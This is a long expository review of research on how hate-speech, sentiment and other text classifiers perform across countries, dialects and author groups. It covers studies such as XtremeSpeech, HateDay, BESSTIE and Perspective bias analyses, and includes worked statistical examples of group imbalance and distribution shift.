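| India | 36 | 48 | 63 | 39 |
| Kenya | 36 | 45 | 42 | 60 |
| Every passage labelled derogatory | 33 | 50 | 33 | 33 |

Each column is a test country. Classifiers trained on the test country scored between 49% and 64%, while those trained elsewhere did little or no better than labelling everything derogatory. The best score for a classifier trained elsewhere was 42%, when it was trained on Kenya and tested on India. On the separate test posts, no classifier trained on another country averaged more than 40% in Brazil, India or Kenya. Maronikolakis and colleagues concluded that detecting extreme speech depends on social and cultural knowledge, and that transfer without information about the target country is not promising.

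Some of these failures result from the mix of labels in the training data. In Brazil, 93% of the passages are labelled derogatory, and a classifier trained there gave that label to every passage from the other three countries. A classifier trained on passages from Germany had at most 16 examples of dangerous speech and recognised none in the other countries. It might have done better with a different decision rule or more examples of the rare label, so its failure doesn't prove that German and Kenyan hostility have nothing in common.

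The countries' datasets also differ in source, language and target. The Brazilian fact-checkers collected passages from WhatsApp groups, the Indian ones from Facebook and Twitter, and the German ones from five public or semi-public platforms. The Brazilian passages are in Portuguese and nearly all the German ones are in German. Among group-directed messages, 65% in India attack religious minorities, 45% in Kenya attack large ethnic groups such as the Kikuyu, 44% in Germany attack immigrants, and 42% in Brazil attack women.

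### India and Kenya in English only

India and Kenya both have English passages, so the two countries can be compared in the same language. Maronikolakis and colleagues trained an English version of BERT on each country's English passages and tested it on both sets. The averages below are for the tuning posts, followed by the test posts.

| Trained on | Indian English | Kenyan English |
|---|---|---|
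| India | 35 / 60 | 37 / 36 |
| Kenya | 35 / 35 | 72 / 67 |

With only English posts, training on Indian instead of Kenyan posts lowered the average on Kenyan posts by more than 30 points in both sets. With all languages included, the loss on the tuning posts was 21 points. Using only English therefore didn't reduce the gap, which is the best evidence in these studies that country can matter apart from language. Hostile posts about Kenyan politics seem difficult for a classifier trained on Indian posts, even when they are in English.

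The size of the gap is less certain. The data contain 2,695 passages entirely in English from Kenya and only 1,056 from India, so the classifier trained on Kenya had a large advantage on Kenyan posts. On the Indian test posts, it did 24 points worse than the classifier trained on India, despite having more than twice as much training data. But the two scored the same on the Indian tuning posts. Each of these Indian sets has only about 106 passages, a tenth of the Indian English data, so a few dangerous ones can change the average a great deal. The classifier trained on India recognised half of the dangerous passages in one set and none in the other.

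The labels are also unreliable. When a second fact-checker relabelled some of the passages without seeing the first label, the two agreed on 63% of them but on only 19% of the dangerous ones. Agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.35 in Germany, 0.13 in Kenya, 0.11 in India and 0.08 in Brazil. This is partly because the definition of dangerous speech requires that the speaker has influence over the audience and that the audience has grievances to exploit, and a reader usually can't tell either from a short text. If fact-checkers from one country can't apply the label consistently, a classifier trained in another country will perform poorly for reasons unrelated to transfer.

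The team also trained one mBERT classifier on all four countries together. It recognised 85% of derogatory, 55% of exclusionary and 50% of dangerous passages, so a single model can learn something about severity when trained on examples from every country. But these figures combine all four countries, so a classifier could do fairly well by labelling Portuguese passages "derogatory", which would usually be right in this dataset.

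### One day on Twitter

For HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues randomly sampled tweets from all those posted in one 24-hour period in September 2022. They drew 20,000 for each of eight languages and four countries, 240,000 in total. English is the main language on Twitter in all four countries, which are the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive but not hateful, or neutral, and the team then ran existing detectors on every sample. Because all the tweets came from the same platform and day, differences between countries cannot be due to differences in platform or date.

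Perspective, a widely used service for detecting toxic comments, was the only specialised detector tested in all four countries. Llama 3.1, a general language model, was also tested zero-shot. The scores are average precision, and a random ranking would score roughly the share of tweets that are hateful.

| Country | Share of hateful tweets | Perspective | Llama 3.1, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
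| India | 1.7% | 42.9% ± 5.8 | 13.4% |
| United States | 0.5% | 12.3% ± 3.4 | 4.9% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 9.1% ± 6.1 | 1.5% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 8.6% ± 6.5 | 2.6% |

Perspective's average precision was far higher in India than in the United States, but hate is also more than three times as common in the Indian sample, which makes a high score easier to reach. In both countries Perspective scored about 25 times as high as a random ranking, and the multiple was higher still in Nigeria and Kenya. These multiples aren't a fair measure either, because high ones are easier to achieve when hate is very rare. The average precision scores show how useful the detector would be on a normal day in each country, but not whether it is better at recognizing hate in Indian tweets than in American ones. The Kenyan result is especially uncertain because it depends on only 31 hateful tweets.

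On the hate speech datasets researchers normally use for testing, Perspective scored 44.1% for Nigeria and 31.6% for Kenya. It scored far lower on the random HateDay tweets, at least partly because hate is much rarer among them.

The clearest sign that local data help comes from Nigeria. A classifier trained on the NaijaHate tweets scored 30.9% on the Nigerian sample, compared with 8.6% for Perspective. Both were scored on the same tweets, so base rates can't explain the gap. However, the gap reflects more than transfer loss, because the two detectors are different models with different training data. Tonneau and colleagues also point out that HateDay's annotation guidelines partly follow the definition used for the Nigerian classifier. The local model had therefore learned a definition of hate closer to the one used to label the test tweets.

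Five open classifiers built for Indian languages or Indian English did poorly on the Indian tweets, scoring between 3.3% and 7.8%, far below Perspective. They were trained to find abusive language, which includes many insults that HateDay labels as offensive but not hateful. Four were also built for a particular Indian language, such as Kannada or Tamil, and would not be expected to cover everything Indian users write.

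### Why the detectors failed

Many false positives were rude tweets that didn't attack anyone for belonging to a group. Across the twelve samples, such tweets made up 32.3% of the 50 that the best detector ranked as most hateful. In the American and Kenyan samples, they outnumbered hateful tweets near the very top of the ranking. Swearing is much more common than hate, so even a detector that rarely confuses the two will rank many rude tweets near the top.

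Detectors also missed some kinds of hate more often than others. Hate aimed at political groups was overrepresented among the missed tweets in 10 of the 12 samples, while hate based on religion was underrepresented in 10. Tonneau and colleagues thought this might depend on what researchers had chosen to study. For each language and country, they compared the targets covered by existing datasets with the targets of the hate they found on Twitter. The best detector performed better where the match was closer (correlation 0.76). The correlation between performance and the amount of labelled data was negative but not significant (−0.47).

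This could explain the contrast between India and the United States. Religious hate, mostly against Muslims, accounted for 41% of hateful tweets in India, and Indian datasets cover it well. Political hate was among the most common kinds in the United States, but American datasets contain relatively little of it. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from only 12 samples and average precision also depends on how common hate is. Tonneau and colleagues didn't retrain a detector on a better mix of targets to see whether it improved.

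The results by language give further reason to doubt that the quantity of data matters most. The best detector scored 37.7% on French tweets and 34.1% on Spanish ones, but only 10.1% on English, the language with the most labelled data. Scores on Arabic (10.2%) and Indonesian (11.1%) were similar to the English score.

### A larger sample with a narrower definition

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) uses 540,000 labelled tweets from the same day as HateDay. For each language and country, the sample includes 30,000 tweets chosen at random and 15,000 chosen in proportion to their likes, replies and shares. The paper defines hate according to Twitter's policy at the time, which covered attacks based on characteristics such as race, religion and gender. Unlike HateDay, it does not count hostility towards political groups as hate.

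Under this definition, an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful across the eight languages, compared with 0.7% across HateDay's samples. The new study also checked labels differently, with one author reviewing every tweet that any annotator had marked as hateful, so the definition may not explain the whole difference. But the definition could easily change which country appears hardest for classifiers. For instance, American detectors would no longer be penalized for missing political hate.

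Agreement among the study's annotators, which indicates how difficult the labelling was, varied by country. Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.64 in the United States, 0.63 in India, 0.53 in Nigeria and 0.51 in Kenya. Detection was therefore harder in Nigeria and Kenya because the labels were less consistent and hate was rarer. Each label was the majority decision of three annotators, and a detector can hardly be expected to match that decision when one of them often disagreed.

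Country is uncertain in these samples because Tonneau and colleagues could match only about a quarter of users to a country from their profile locations. People who state a real location may write differently from those who leave the field empty or enter a joke. The team therefore treats the country results as a secondary check and bases its main conclusions on the language samples.

Those conclusions suggest that a detector can be useful even where its classifications are unreliable. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language, and GPT-5.1, used zero-shot, caught much of the hate only by flagging many harmless tweets. Yet the best trained detectors placed about half of all hateful tweets among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so moderators could start with those and find hate much faster than by reading at random. In the team's simulation, about 1,000 moderators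 could prevent most exposure to hate in German. Arabic needed at least ten times as many, partly because it has more tweets and partly because detection was worse, so moderators had to read more of them.

Twitter's moderation left 80% of hateful tweets online after five months. In the four-country sample, hateful tweets disappeared 5.5 percentage points more often than comparable tweets, but without India the difference was 1.3 points and no longer significant. These figures reflect staffing, policy and users deleting their own posts, so they are not evidence that Twitter's classifiers worked better in India.

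### Which tasks and directions lose the most

GENDIS and XtremeSpeech use different measures, but a rough common scale is possible. A classifier that always gives the most common answer provides a baseline, and the question is how much of a local classifier's lead over that baseline remains after training on other countries:

share kept = (score after training elsewhere − baseline) / (score after training locally − baseline)

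The baseline for detecting gender references in GENDIS is about 0.35, so SetFit kept (0.75 − 0.35) / (0.84 − 0.35), or roughly 80%, of its lead over the baseline. For stance, where the baseline is 0.21, it kept about half. In XtremeSpeech, mBERT kept about 30% of its lead from Kenya to India and 20% from India to Kenya. In the English-only comparison, less than 10% of the lead remained in either direction on the test posts.

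This ordering makes sense given what each task requires. Words such as "she" and "woman" often reveal a gender reference, and many comments in all three GENDIS countries contain some English. To classify stance, a classifier has to distinguish compliments from stereotypes. The severity of a threat can depend on who is speaking and what has recently happened between two groups. The comparison is rough because XtremeSpeech has much noisier labels and its classifiers were trained on a single country, while those in GENDIS were trained on two.

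Transfer was also uneven in XtremeSpeech. A classifier trained on Kenyan passages recognised 29% of the dangerous passages from India, but one trained on Indian passages recognised only 6% of those from Kenya. A shortage of Indian examples can't be the reason, since the data contain 1,361 dangerous passages from India and only 768 from Kenya. The Indian passages may be too specific to transfer well. Their four most frequent words are "muslims", "muslim", "hindu" and "hindus", whereas the third most frequent word in the Kenyan passages is "killed", which can signal danger in any country.

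In GENDIS, classifiers performed worst on India when the test country was left out of training, but India had the highest scores in HateDay. These results are compatible, and neither shows that India is easy or difficult for classifiers in general. The GENDIS training data contained no comments from Indian channels and little text in Indian languages. HateDay tested ready-made detectors on a kind of hate that researchers had already studied, in a sample where hate was relatively common.

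None of the three datasets fully isolates the effect of country. GENDIS uses one platform, but its countries also differ in language and annotators. In the full XtremeSpeech comparison, countries differ in language, annotators and platform, and the English-only version removes only the language difference. HateDay keeps the platform and date the same, but its country samples represent everything people in each country tweeted, which would include some Hindi and Swahili. A cleaner test would use posts in one language from one platform, give every country the same number of training posts, and have the same annotators label a shared portion.

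## How unequal group sizes affect errors

If women wrote only a tenth of the training posts, a classifier can do worse on women's posts for two reasons. The training data may contain too few examples of words that mostly women use. Or the data may contain enough examples, but the classifier learns men's usage of words that the two groups use differently, because men wrote most of the posts. Collecting more posts in the same proportions fixes the first problem but not the second.

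### Why the larger group decides

Training normally minimises the average loss over all posts, where loss is a measure of how wrong the classifier is about a post. If a share p of the training posts comes from group A and the rest from group B, the average is

R = p·R_A + (1 − p)·R_B

where R_A and R_B are the average losses on each group. With p = 0.9, a change that lowers group A's loss by 0.01 is worth making as long as it raises group B's by less than 0.09.

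Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a word is positive in 30% of the men's posts that contain it and 80% of the women's, and that the classifier uses only this word. It gives the word whichever label the word has more often in the training data.

| Posts with the word written by men | Positive overall | Label learned | Errors on men's posts | Errors on women's posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Negative | 30% | 80% |
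| 50% | 55% | Positive | 70% | 20% |

The label flips when men's share drops below 60%. Group size determines which gender gets the extra errors, but they occur only because men and women use the word differently. With a separate rule for each gender, the error rates would be 30% for men and 20% for women.

The meaning a classifier learns for a word depends on who wrote the posts containing that word, not on who wrote the collection as a whole. If men wrote 90% of all posts but women used this word more than six times as often, the classifier would learn the women's meaning.

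When a classifier gives a probability instead of a bare label, the compromise shifts gradually with group size but still favors the larger group. Under squared error, the best single probability for the word is the overall rate, 0.35 in the first row. This is 0.05 from the men's true rate and 0.45 from the women's, so it adds 0.0025 to the men's average squared error and 0.2025 to the women's, 81 times as much. The ratio is always (p / (1 − p))², which is 9² here because there are nine times as many men as women.

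*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) points out that a smaller group's disadvantage can grow over time. People who get poor results from a system may stop using it, so the next training set contains even fewer of them. Even a model that starts out fair can become unfair as a result.

Unequal group sizes don't cause unequal error rates if men and women use the word the same way. If it is positive in 35% of posts by either gender, the classifier errs on 35% of men's uses and 35% of women's, whether women wrote half of the posts or 1% of them. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) describe the general case in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, where only sampling chance can produce a gap between two groups with identical distributions. Thelwall's hotel reviews seem close to this case, since changing the gender of the training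 reviewers hardly changed the scores.

A model that uses context can also avoid a compromise by learning both meanings, if the rest of the post shows which one the author intends.

### Too few examples of a word

A classifier can be less accurate for a small group even when words mean the same thing in every group. *How big data is unfair* argues that this would happen with perfectly unbiased training data, because a classifier generally improves with more examples and the smaller group supplies fewer of them.

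Suppose only women use a certain word, about once in 200 posts, and 70% of its uses are positive. A training set with 1,000 posts by women will contain it about five times. In five random uses, negative ones outnumber positive ones 16% of the time, and the classifier then learns that the word is negative. With 5,000 posts by women, the word appears about 25 times and the risk falls to 2%. A rarer word, which women use once in 1,000 posts, has a 37% chance of not appearing at all in 1,000 posts by women.

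This kind of shortage does harm only because men don't use the word. If they used it in the same way, the classifier could learn its meaning from their posts. These counts matter less for a fine-tuned language model, which may have learned the word before fine-tuning. Giving women's posts more weight in training would shift the compromise in their favour, but the classifier would still have only five examples to learn from.

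More data can even make a classifier worse for the smaller group while improving it overall. In the earlier example of a word that men and women use differently, a classifier might learn the word from just five posts, drawn from a mix that is 90% male. There is a 24% chance that most of the five are positive, in which case the classifier learns the women's meaning. Averaged over many such training sets, it misclassifies 39% of men's uses and 66% of women's. With unlimited posts from the same mix, it misclassifies 30% of men's uses and 80% of women's.

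*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) proves something similar for a single predictor that two groups share. An unlucky training sample can lower one group's loss, but it then raises the other group's loss by more, when each group's loss is weighted as in training. The paper also shows that such errors can affect the groups unequally even when both have the same number of examples. For instance, if a classifier has learned the wrong weight for a word, the mistake does more harm to accuracy in the group that uses the word more often.

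### Telling a shortage from a compromise

Chen and colleagues split the difference between two groups' errors into three parts:

gap = difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the information available. Bias is the error a method makes consistently, whichever sample it is trained on, and variance is the error that comes from training on one particular sample rather than another. Forcing one model to compromise between groups increases bias, while having too few examples from a group mainly increases variance. If the gap in error between groups comes from noise, neither more examples nor a better model will close it without making predictions worse for someone, and the remedy is to collect other information about each case.

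Chen and colleagues studied the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive care patients, using a logistic regression on word counts to predict which patients would die in hospital. They grouped the notes by the patient's ethnicity, not the writer's. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up only 3% of the data and White patients made up 71%. Deaths were also rarest among Hispanic patients, which makes a low error easier to reach, but Black patients had almost the same death rate and a much higher error. As the training set grew, errors fell for every group and some of the gaps narrowed. For cancer patients, however, Chen and colleagues estimated that more notes wouldn't help, and recommended adding other data, such as laboratory results.

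A second experiment used 13,244 Goodreads reviews of books by 100 popular authors. Gender here refers to the book's author, not the reviewer, and 18% of the reviews were of books by women. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted each review's star rating from its text. Its mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. Training on more reviews in the same gender proportions lowered both errors, but the gap remained.

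Chen and colleagues then kept the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and increased the number of reviews of women's books from a tenth of that to an equal number. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's. The team concluded that collecting more reviews of women's books could remove the gap entirely.

The result also suggests a compromise. The balanced set had about as many reviews of women's books as the full training set and far fewer of men's, yet the error for women's books was much lower. Having fewer reviews of men's books therefore seems to have reduced that error. This evidence is weak because the balanced test used linear regression, while the earlier scores came from the random forest.

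The gap between groups can narrow without helping the smaller group much. When Aguirre and colleagues balanced the MULTITASK depression data, both of their fairness measures improved considerably, but the score for white women fell far more than the score for men of colour rose.

### How error falls as a group supplies more posts

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested a formula that Rolf and colleagues had proposed in *Representation Matters* (2021). It relates the loss on a group g to the number of training examples from that group, n_g, and the total number from all groups, n:

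loss_g = σ_g² · n_g^(−a) + τ_g² · n^(−b) + δ_g

The first term is the loss that only the group's own posts can reduce, such as errors on words nobody else uses. The second term shrinks with posts from anyone, because much of what a classifier learns about abuse or sadness applies to every author. The last term, δ_g, is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. The positive exponents a and b set how fast the first two terms shrink. All the constants can differ between groups, and researchers estimate them by training many classifiers on different amounts and mixtures of data.

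Each additional post shrinks the terms by less than the one before. If a is 0.5, halving the first term takes four times as many posts from the group. In an invented example, a and b are both 0.5, σ² is 3, τ² is 2, δ is 0.10 for both men and women, and the training set has 9,000 posts by men and 1,000 by women. The loss is 0.152 for men and 0.215 for women. Replacing 1,000 of the men's posts with women's lowers the women's loss by 0.028 and raises the men's by only 0.002. The average loss falls even if women write only a tenth of the posts the classifier later handles. Once the groups are equal, the same swap lowers the women's loss by much less, under 0.004 when their posts go from 5,000 to 6,000.

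Estimating the two terms separately requires changing a group's share while the total stays fixed, and also changing the total. Williams and colleagues did the first with their fixed labelling budget and the second with their full budget.

The formula accounts for a shortage of examples from a group, but not for the compromise a classifier must make between groups. It therefore implies that adding posts from other groups never raises a group's error rate, but in the word example adding them can. With 100 uses by women and 60 by men, 61% of the uses are positive, and the classifier errs on 20% of the women's uses. If the men's uses rise to 900, it errs on 80% of the women's uses, even though their number is unchanged.

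The formula also can't predict a cross-group score, because the first term becomes infinite when n_g is zero. Real classifiers retain some ability on an unseen group. For example, classifiers that Koch and colleagues trained on two countries still had some ability on a third, though their larger training sets didn't make up for the missing country.

### Tests on toxic comments

Alloula and colleagues found the formula hard to fit. In their chest X-ray data, the estimate of τ for one gender was 3,137, with a standard deviation of 13,746, and small changes in the data gave very different results. They suggest that the formula worked for Rolf and colleagues because every group in that study improved when it supplied more of the data. In the X-ray data, some groups didn't improve at all, so there was no curve to fit. The team therefore fitted straight lines, which show roughly how much a group's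 share matters but can't show diminishing returns.

In their experiments on text, they fine-tuned BERT to detect toxicity on 24,000 online comments from the Civil Comments collection, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Most of the groups are defined by what a comment mentions, not by who wrote it. The table gives the estimated rise in a group's balanced accuracy as its share goes from 0% to 100%, averaged over the two groups in each split.

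| How the comments were split | Rise in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mentions sexual orientation or not | 0.094 |
| Mentions race or not | 0.037 |
| Mentions religion or not | 0.031 |
| Mentions gender or not | 0.023 |
| Written before or after 2017 | 0.013 |
| At random | 0.008 |

The random split shows how large a rise can appear when the groups don't differ. By that standard, the share of comments mentioning gender mattered little, but the share mentioning sexual orientation mattered a good deal.

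These figures probably understate the effect of leaving a group out completely, because the model had trained on 17,920 randomly chosen comments before the experiment. Even at a share of 0%, it had trained on some labelled examples. About 3% of comments mention sexual orientation, 9% race, 16% religion and 20% gender. A larger share helped more for rarer topics, as diminishing returns would predict.

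Alloula and colleagues favour a different explanation. A language model turns each comment into a list of numbers, and they propose that a group's share matters when the model represents the two groups differently. To measure this, they compare the representations of comments with the same label and calculate a distance between 0 (identical distributions) and 1 (no overlap). If this distance is at most ε, and only the final layer of the model changes during fine-tuning, they prove that

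change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

where both changes are absolute differences between two classifiers trained on different mixtures. With ε = 0.02, for example, changing the mixture can move a group's accuracy by at most four percentage points more than overall accuracy. The result gives only an upper limit, so a large distance doesn't guarantee that the mixture matters. When the team retrained only the final layer on the comments, the rise in balanced accuracy was never more than 0.004, even for sexual orientation.

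Across the X-ray, skin-image and comment data, groups that were further apart tended to be more sensitive to their share of the training set. The comment data alone can't show whether distance explains this sensitivity, because two simpler explanations fit about as well. The effect of a group's share was strongly correlated with the model's prior accuracy on that group (0.93) and with the group's class imbalance (−0.95), though neither pattern held consistently in the image data. Toxic comments made up 26% of those mentioning sexual orientation or race but only 10% or 11% of the others, so changing the mixture could also change the proportion of toxic comments in the training set.

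## How differences in wording, topic and meaning affect errors

People in two groups may spell words differently, write about different topics, or use the same word with different meanings. Differences in spelling and topic change the text of the posts, while a difference in meaning can also change which label is correct. Researchers can detect unfamiliar text by collecting posts, but they need people to label posts to detect when familiar text has a different meaning.

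### Text and labels as separate distributions

Let p(x) be the probability that someone in a group writes the text x, and p(y|x) the probability that this text deserves the label y when someone in that group wrote it. Their product describes how often the text and the label occur together:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

Covariate shift means that only the distribution of texts, p(x), differs between the training and test groups. Concept shift means that the probability of a label given the text, p(y|x), differs, whether or not p(x) does too.

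Unlabelled posts from the test group can help with covariate shift. Let r(x) be the classifier's expected loss on the text x. If both groups' labels follow the same p(y|x), then r(x) is the same for both, and the average loss on the test group is

R_T = Σ p_T(x) · r(x) = Σ p_S(x) · w(x) · r(x), with w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

Labelled posts from the training group can therefore stand in for the test group's posts if each one counts w(x) times. If complaints about power cuts make up 2% of the training group's posts and 10% of the test group's, each such training post counts five times. Few posts occur word for word in both groups, so the weights have to come from a second classifier that estimates the probability that a post came from the test group. If this classifier is trained on equally many posts from each group, a post with a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The test group's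 posts don't need labels. But weighting can't help with text that the training group never writes, because there is no labelled post to weight.

Unlabelled posts can't reveal concept shift, where the same text should be labelled differently in different groups. In New Zealand, tramping is hiking, so "What a tramp!" could be praise for a long walk there and an insult to a woman elsewhere. Suppose this sentence makes up 0.1% of posts in both groups, but is abusive 90% of the time in one and 5% in the other. A million unlabelled posts from either group will contain about 1,000 copies, so the two collections will look the same. The distribution of posts, p(x), doesn't determine how likely each label is for a given post, p(y|x), so somebody has to label posts from the test group.

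The type of shift also depends on how much of the text the classifier uses. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out that two texts with different labels can have the same features. "Not good, just expensive" and "good, not just expensive" contain the same four words, so a classifier that counts single words must give them the same score. If one group mostly writes the first sentence and the other mostly writes the second, the correct label for those word counts usually differs between the groups, even though everyone agrees on what each sentence means. The difference between the groups is then covariate shift in the full text but concept shift in the features. A model that uses word order can avoid this problem.

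### Spelling, dialect and mixed languages

Suppose a word-count classifier for depression has learned from people who write "feeling hopeless today", and it is then given the post "feelin hopless 2day". In this invented example, the classifier's constant is −2, the weight of "hopeless" is 3, and the other words it learned have weights near zero. The standard spelling scores 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.73. The other version contains no word with a weight, so only the constant is left and it scores 1 / (1 + e^2) = 0.12. More careful training on the same posts wouldn't fix this error, because it arises when the program turns text into numbers.

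A fine-tuned language model can process a word that was not in its training data, because its tokenizer breaks rare words into shorter pieces. Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025), in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, give the example of "doing", which may be one piece, while "doin" may become "do" and "in". The tokenizer builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging pieces that often occur next to each other in a sample of text, so a spelling that is missing from the sample never becomes a single piece. Many tokenizers also separate digits from letters first, which keeps "2day" in two pieces however often people write it. The model then has to learn from context what the pieces mean together. If its training data before fine-tuning included few informal posts, it may represent the word badly, and the final layer uses that representation to assign a label.

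Wegmann and her co-authors measured the effect by training small BERT models with different tokenizers. The rules for first splitting the text, such as whether to separate digits from letters, affected performance most. The best tokenizer settings also differed between detecting sentiment, where spelling shouldn't change the answer, and recognising an author's style, where spelling is a useful clue.

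Code-mixing (using two languages in one post) causes similar errors. "Yaar, this phone is bakwas" means roughly "Mate, this phone is rubbish". A word-count classifier trained on British reviews has no weight for either Hindi word, so it scores the post as neutral. An English language model will split "bakwas" into pieces, but it can't connect them with "rubbish" if its earlier training included little Hindi.

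*BESSTIE* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for sentiment and sarcasm in Australian, Indian and British English. It contains Google reviews of places in the three countries and comments from Reddit forums about those countries, so country is assigned by place or forum, not by what the writers say about themselves. According to *DiaLLM* (2026), it is the only English dialect benchmark that specifically covers these three varieties. Srirag and colleagues fine-tuned nine language models on each variety and tested them on the same variety. The scores are macro-F1, averaged over the models.

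| Task | Australia | India | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment, Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Sarcasm, Reddit comments | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

These within-group scores show that some groups' posts are harder to classify than others, and dialect is an obvious possible cause. In a sample of 90 Indian posts that the Mistral model had misclassified, the team found 97 dialect features and eight cases of code-mixing. They found only nine dialect features in 70 misclassified Australian posts and seven in 53 British ones. But the team didn't count these features in correctly classified posts. If the features are just as common in correctly classified Indian posts, they may have little to do with the errors.

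Dialect is also unlikely to explain most of the gap on Google reviews. In a preliminary test, Srirag and colleagues used a smaller model, DistilBERT, with the reviewers' own star ratings as labels. DistilBERT scored 0.76 on Indian reviews and 0.79 on Australian ones, a gap of 0.03 instead of 0.30. The reviews were in the same dialects, but the model and the labels were both different, so either could account for the smaller gap. Training problems probably contributed to the larger one. One of the nine models, Qwen, averaged 0.45 on the reviews, about what a classifier would get by calling every review positive.

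The team also trained Mistral, the best of the nine models, on one variety and tested it on another. Sentiment scores stayed fairly stable, while sarcasm scores fell noticeably. This suggests that unfamiliar dialect alone does little to lower a large language model's scores, since the dialects differ just as much in both tasks. Recognising sarcasm often requires knowing what people in a country would find absurd, which a reader can't get from the wording. The mix of labels could also have contributed to the fall, as 42% of the Australian comments were sarcastic but only 13% of the Indian ones.

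Rewriting standard English into other varieties is a more direct way to isolate wording, because the right answer stays the same and only p(x) changes. *Trans-EnV* (2025) rewrote question-answering tests this way and ran seven large language models on them. Dialect versions lowered scores by an average of 1.3% on questions about facts and 4.7% on questions that required reasoning. Versions imitating learners of English lowered them by 10.9% and 22.6%, respectively. Models with strong reasoning abilities lost less. Srirag and colleagues caution that such rewriting mostly changes grammar and misses much of the spelling, vocabulary and cultural reference in real posts, so the losses on real dialect could be larger.

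Model size also seems to affect errors. *FLUKE* (2025) tested sentiment detection on modified sentences from film reviews and found that smaller pretrained models were generally less robust than large language models. The smaller classifiers used in most studies of author groups may therefore be less robust than results on large models suggest.

*DialectLLM* (2026) argues that errors on dialect also arise because a model can't reliably understand users if it can't tell whether they speak Canadian, Nigerian or Philippine English. Even strong models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.1, had trouble telling dialects apart. But people often understand a sentence without being able to say where its author comes from, so a model that can't identify a dialect may still understand it. The benchmark tests whether models can identify and write dialects, so it doesn't show how many posts they would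 misclassify.

### Topics and names

A classifier can also learn to associate a harmless word with a label because of the topics in its training posts. Suppose most training posts that contain "Muslim" are attacks on Muslims. A word-count model will then give the word a positive weight, which raises the hate score of "Eid Mubarak to all my Muslim friends". Everyone agrees that the greeting is harmless, so this is covariate shift. The error arises because the training group wrote too few harmless posts containing the word. A language model could use the rest of the greeting to correct the score, but it doesn't always do so.

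Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, report example scores from Perspective, which rates toxicity from 0 to 1. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. A prayer for suffering Muslims scored 0.67, but 0.36 with "people" instead of "muslims". Perspective also missed local insults. A tweet about "presstitutes", an Indian slur for journalists, scored 0.18, but 0.71 with "prostitutes in the press" instead. A sentence containing a common Hindi obscenity scored 0.10, but 0.97 with the English equivalent.

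To find such words systematically, Ghosh and colleagues ran Perspective on 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. For each country, they picked words that were unusually common in tweets with high toxicity scores and more typical of that country than of the others. But a harmless word can be common in toxic tweets because the people it refers to are often attacked. The team therefore inserted each noun or name into 33 fixed sentences, such as "I really dislike ___", and measured how the score changed. Only the word changed, so any difference in score was due to it.

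The words fell into four clusters. In India, one contained strong English insults, which raised the score of every sentence. A second contained words such as "muslim", "feminist" and "indian", which raised scores most in sentences that were neither clearly harmless nor clearly toxic. A third contained words such as "presstitute", which had a weaker effect than their meaning would justify. The fourth hardly changed the scores, and included both harmless words and "congi", a slur for supporters of India's Congress Party.

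The team then asked 25 people in each country how offensive the words were. Indian raters saw no significant difference between the "muslim" cluster and the one that left scores unchanged, so words they found mostly harmless were changing Perspective's scores. Nigerian raters found the corresponding first cluster clearly more offensive than the last. That first cluster included "maggot" and "junkie" as well as "feminist" and "africans", and the ratings suggest that not every word in it was a false alarm.

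Removing the misleading words from the training data didn't solve the problem. Because Perspective's own training data weren't available, Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT on Civil Comments and chose 120 of the words their method had flagged. They tried two approaches: deleting every training comment that contained one of these words, and replacing the words with a marker for an unknown word. The retrained models were slightly worse on most measures of bias. F1 for detecting toxicity fell from 0.70 to 0.60 with deletion and to 0.63 with replacement. Further training on a subset with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments for each word had little effect on bias or performance.

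If no training comment contains "muslim", a word-count model gives the word no weight, so it can't raise a score directly. But a language model still represents the word using what it learned before fine-tuning. If that representation is close to those of words that occur in toxic comments, fine-tuning on those other words also raises the score for "muslim". The team suspects that this causes the remaining bias. However, the 120 words probably included some real insults, and deleting comments that contain those would make any toxicity detector worse.

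### Topic as a confounder of style

Topic can also make men and women seem to write in different styles when they are writing different kinds of text. *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media* (Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen, 2014) describes Herring and Paolillo's study of blogs. As in earlier research, women used more words that involve the reader, such as "I" and "you", and men used more words that convey information. But women were also more likely to write diary blogs, and men to write blogs that comment on links. Within each type of blog, the gender differences in word use were no longer significant.

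A classifier could also make more errors on one gender's posts because of the kinds of posts they write. Suppose it gets 20% of diary posts and 10% of link posts wrong, whoever wrote them. If 70% of women's posts and 30% of men's are diary posts, its error rate will be 17% on women's posts and 13% on men's. Comparing men and women within each kind of post would show equal error rates, which indicates that the gap comes from the diary style. The classifier still makes more errors on women's posts overall, so explaining the gap doesn't make it less of a problem for women.

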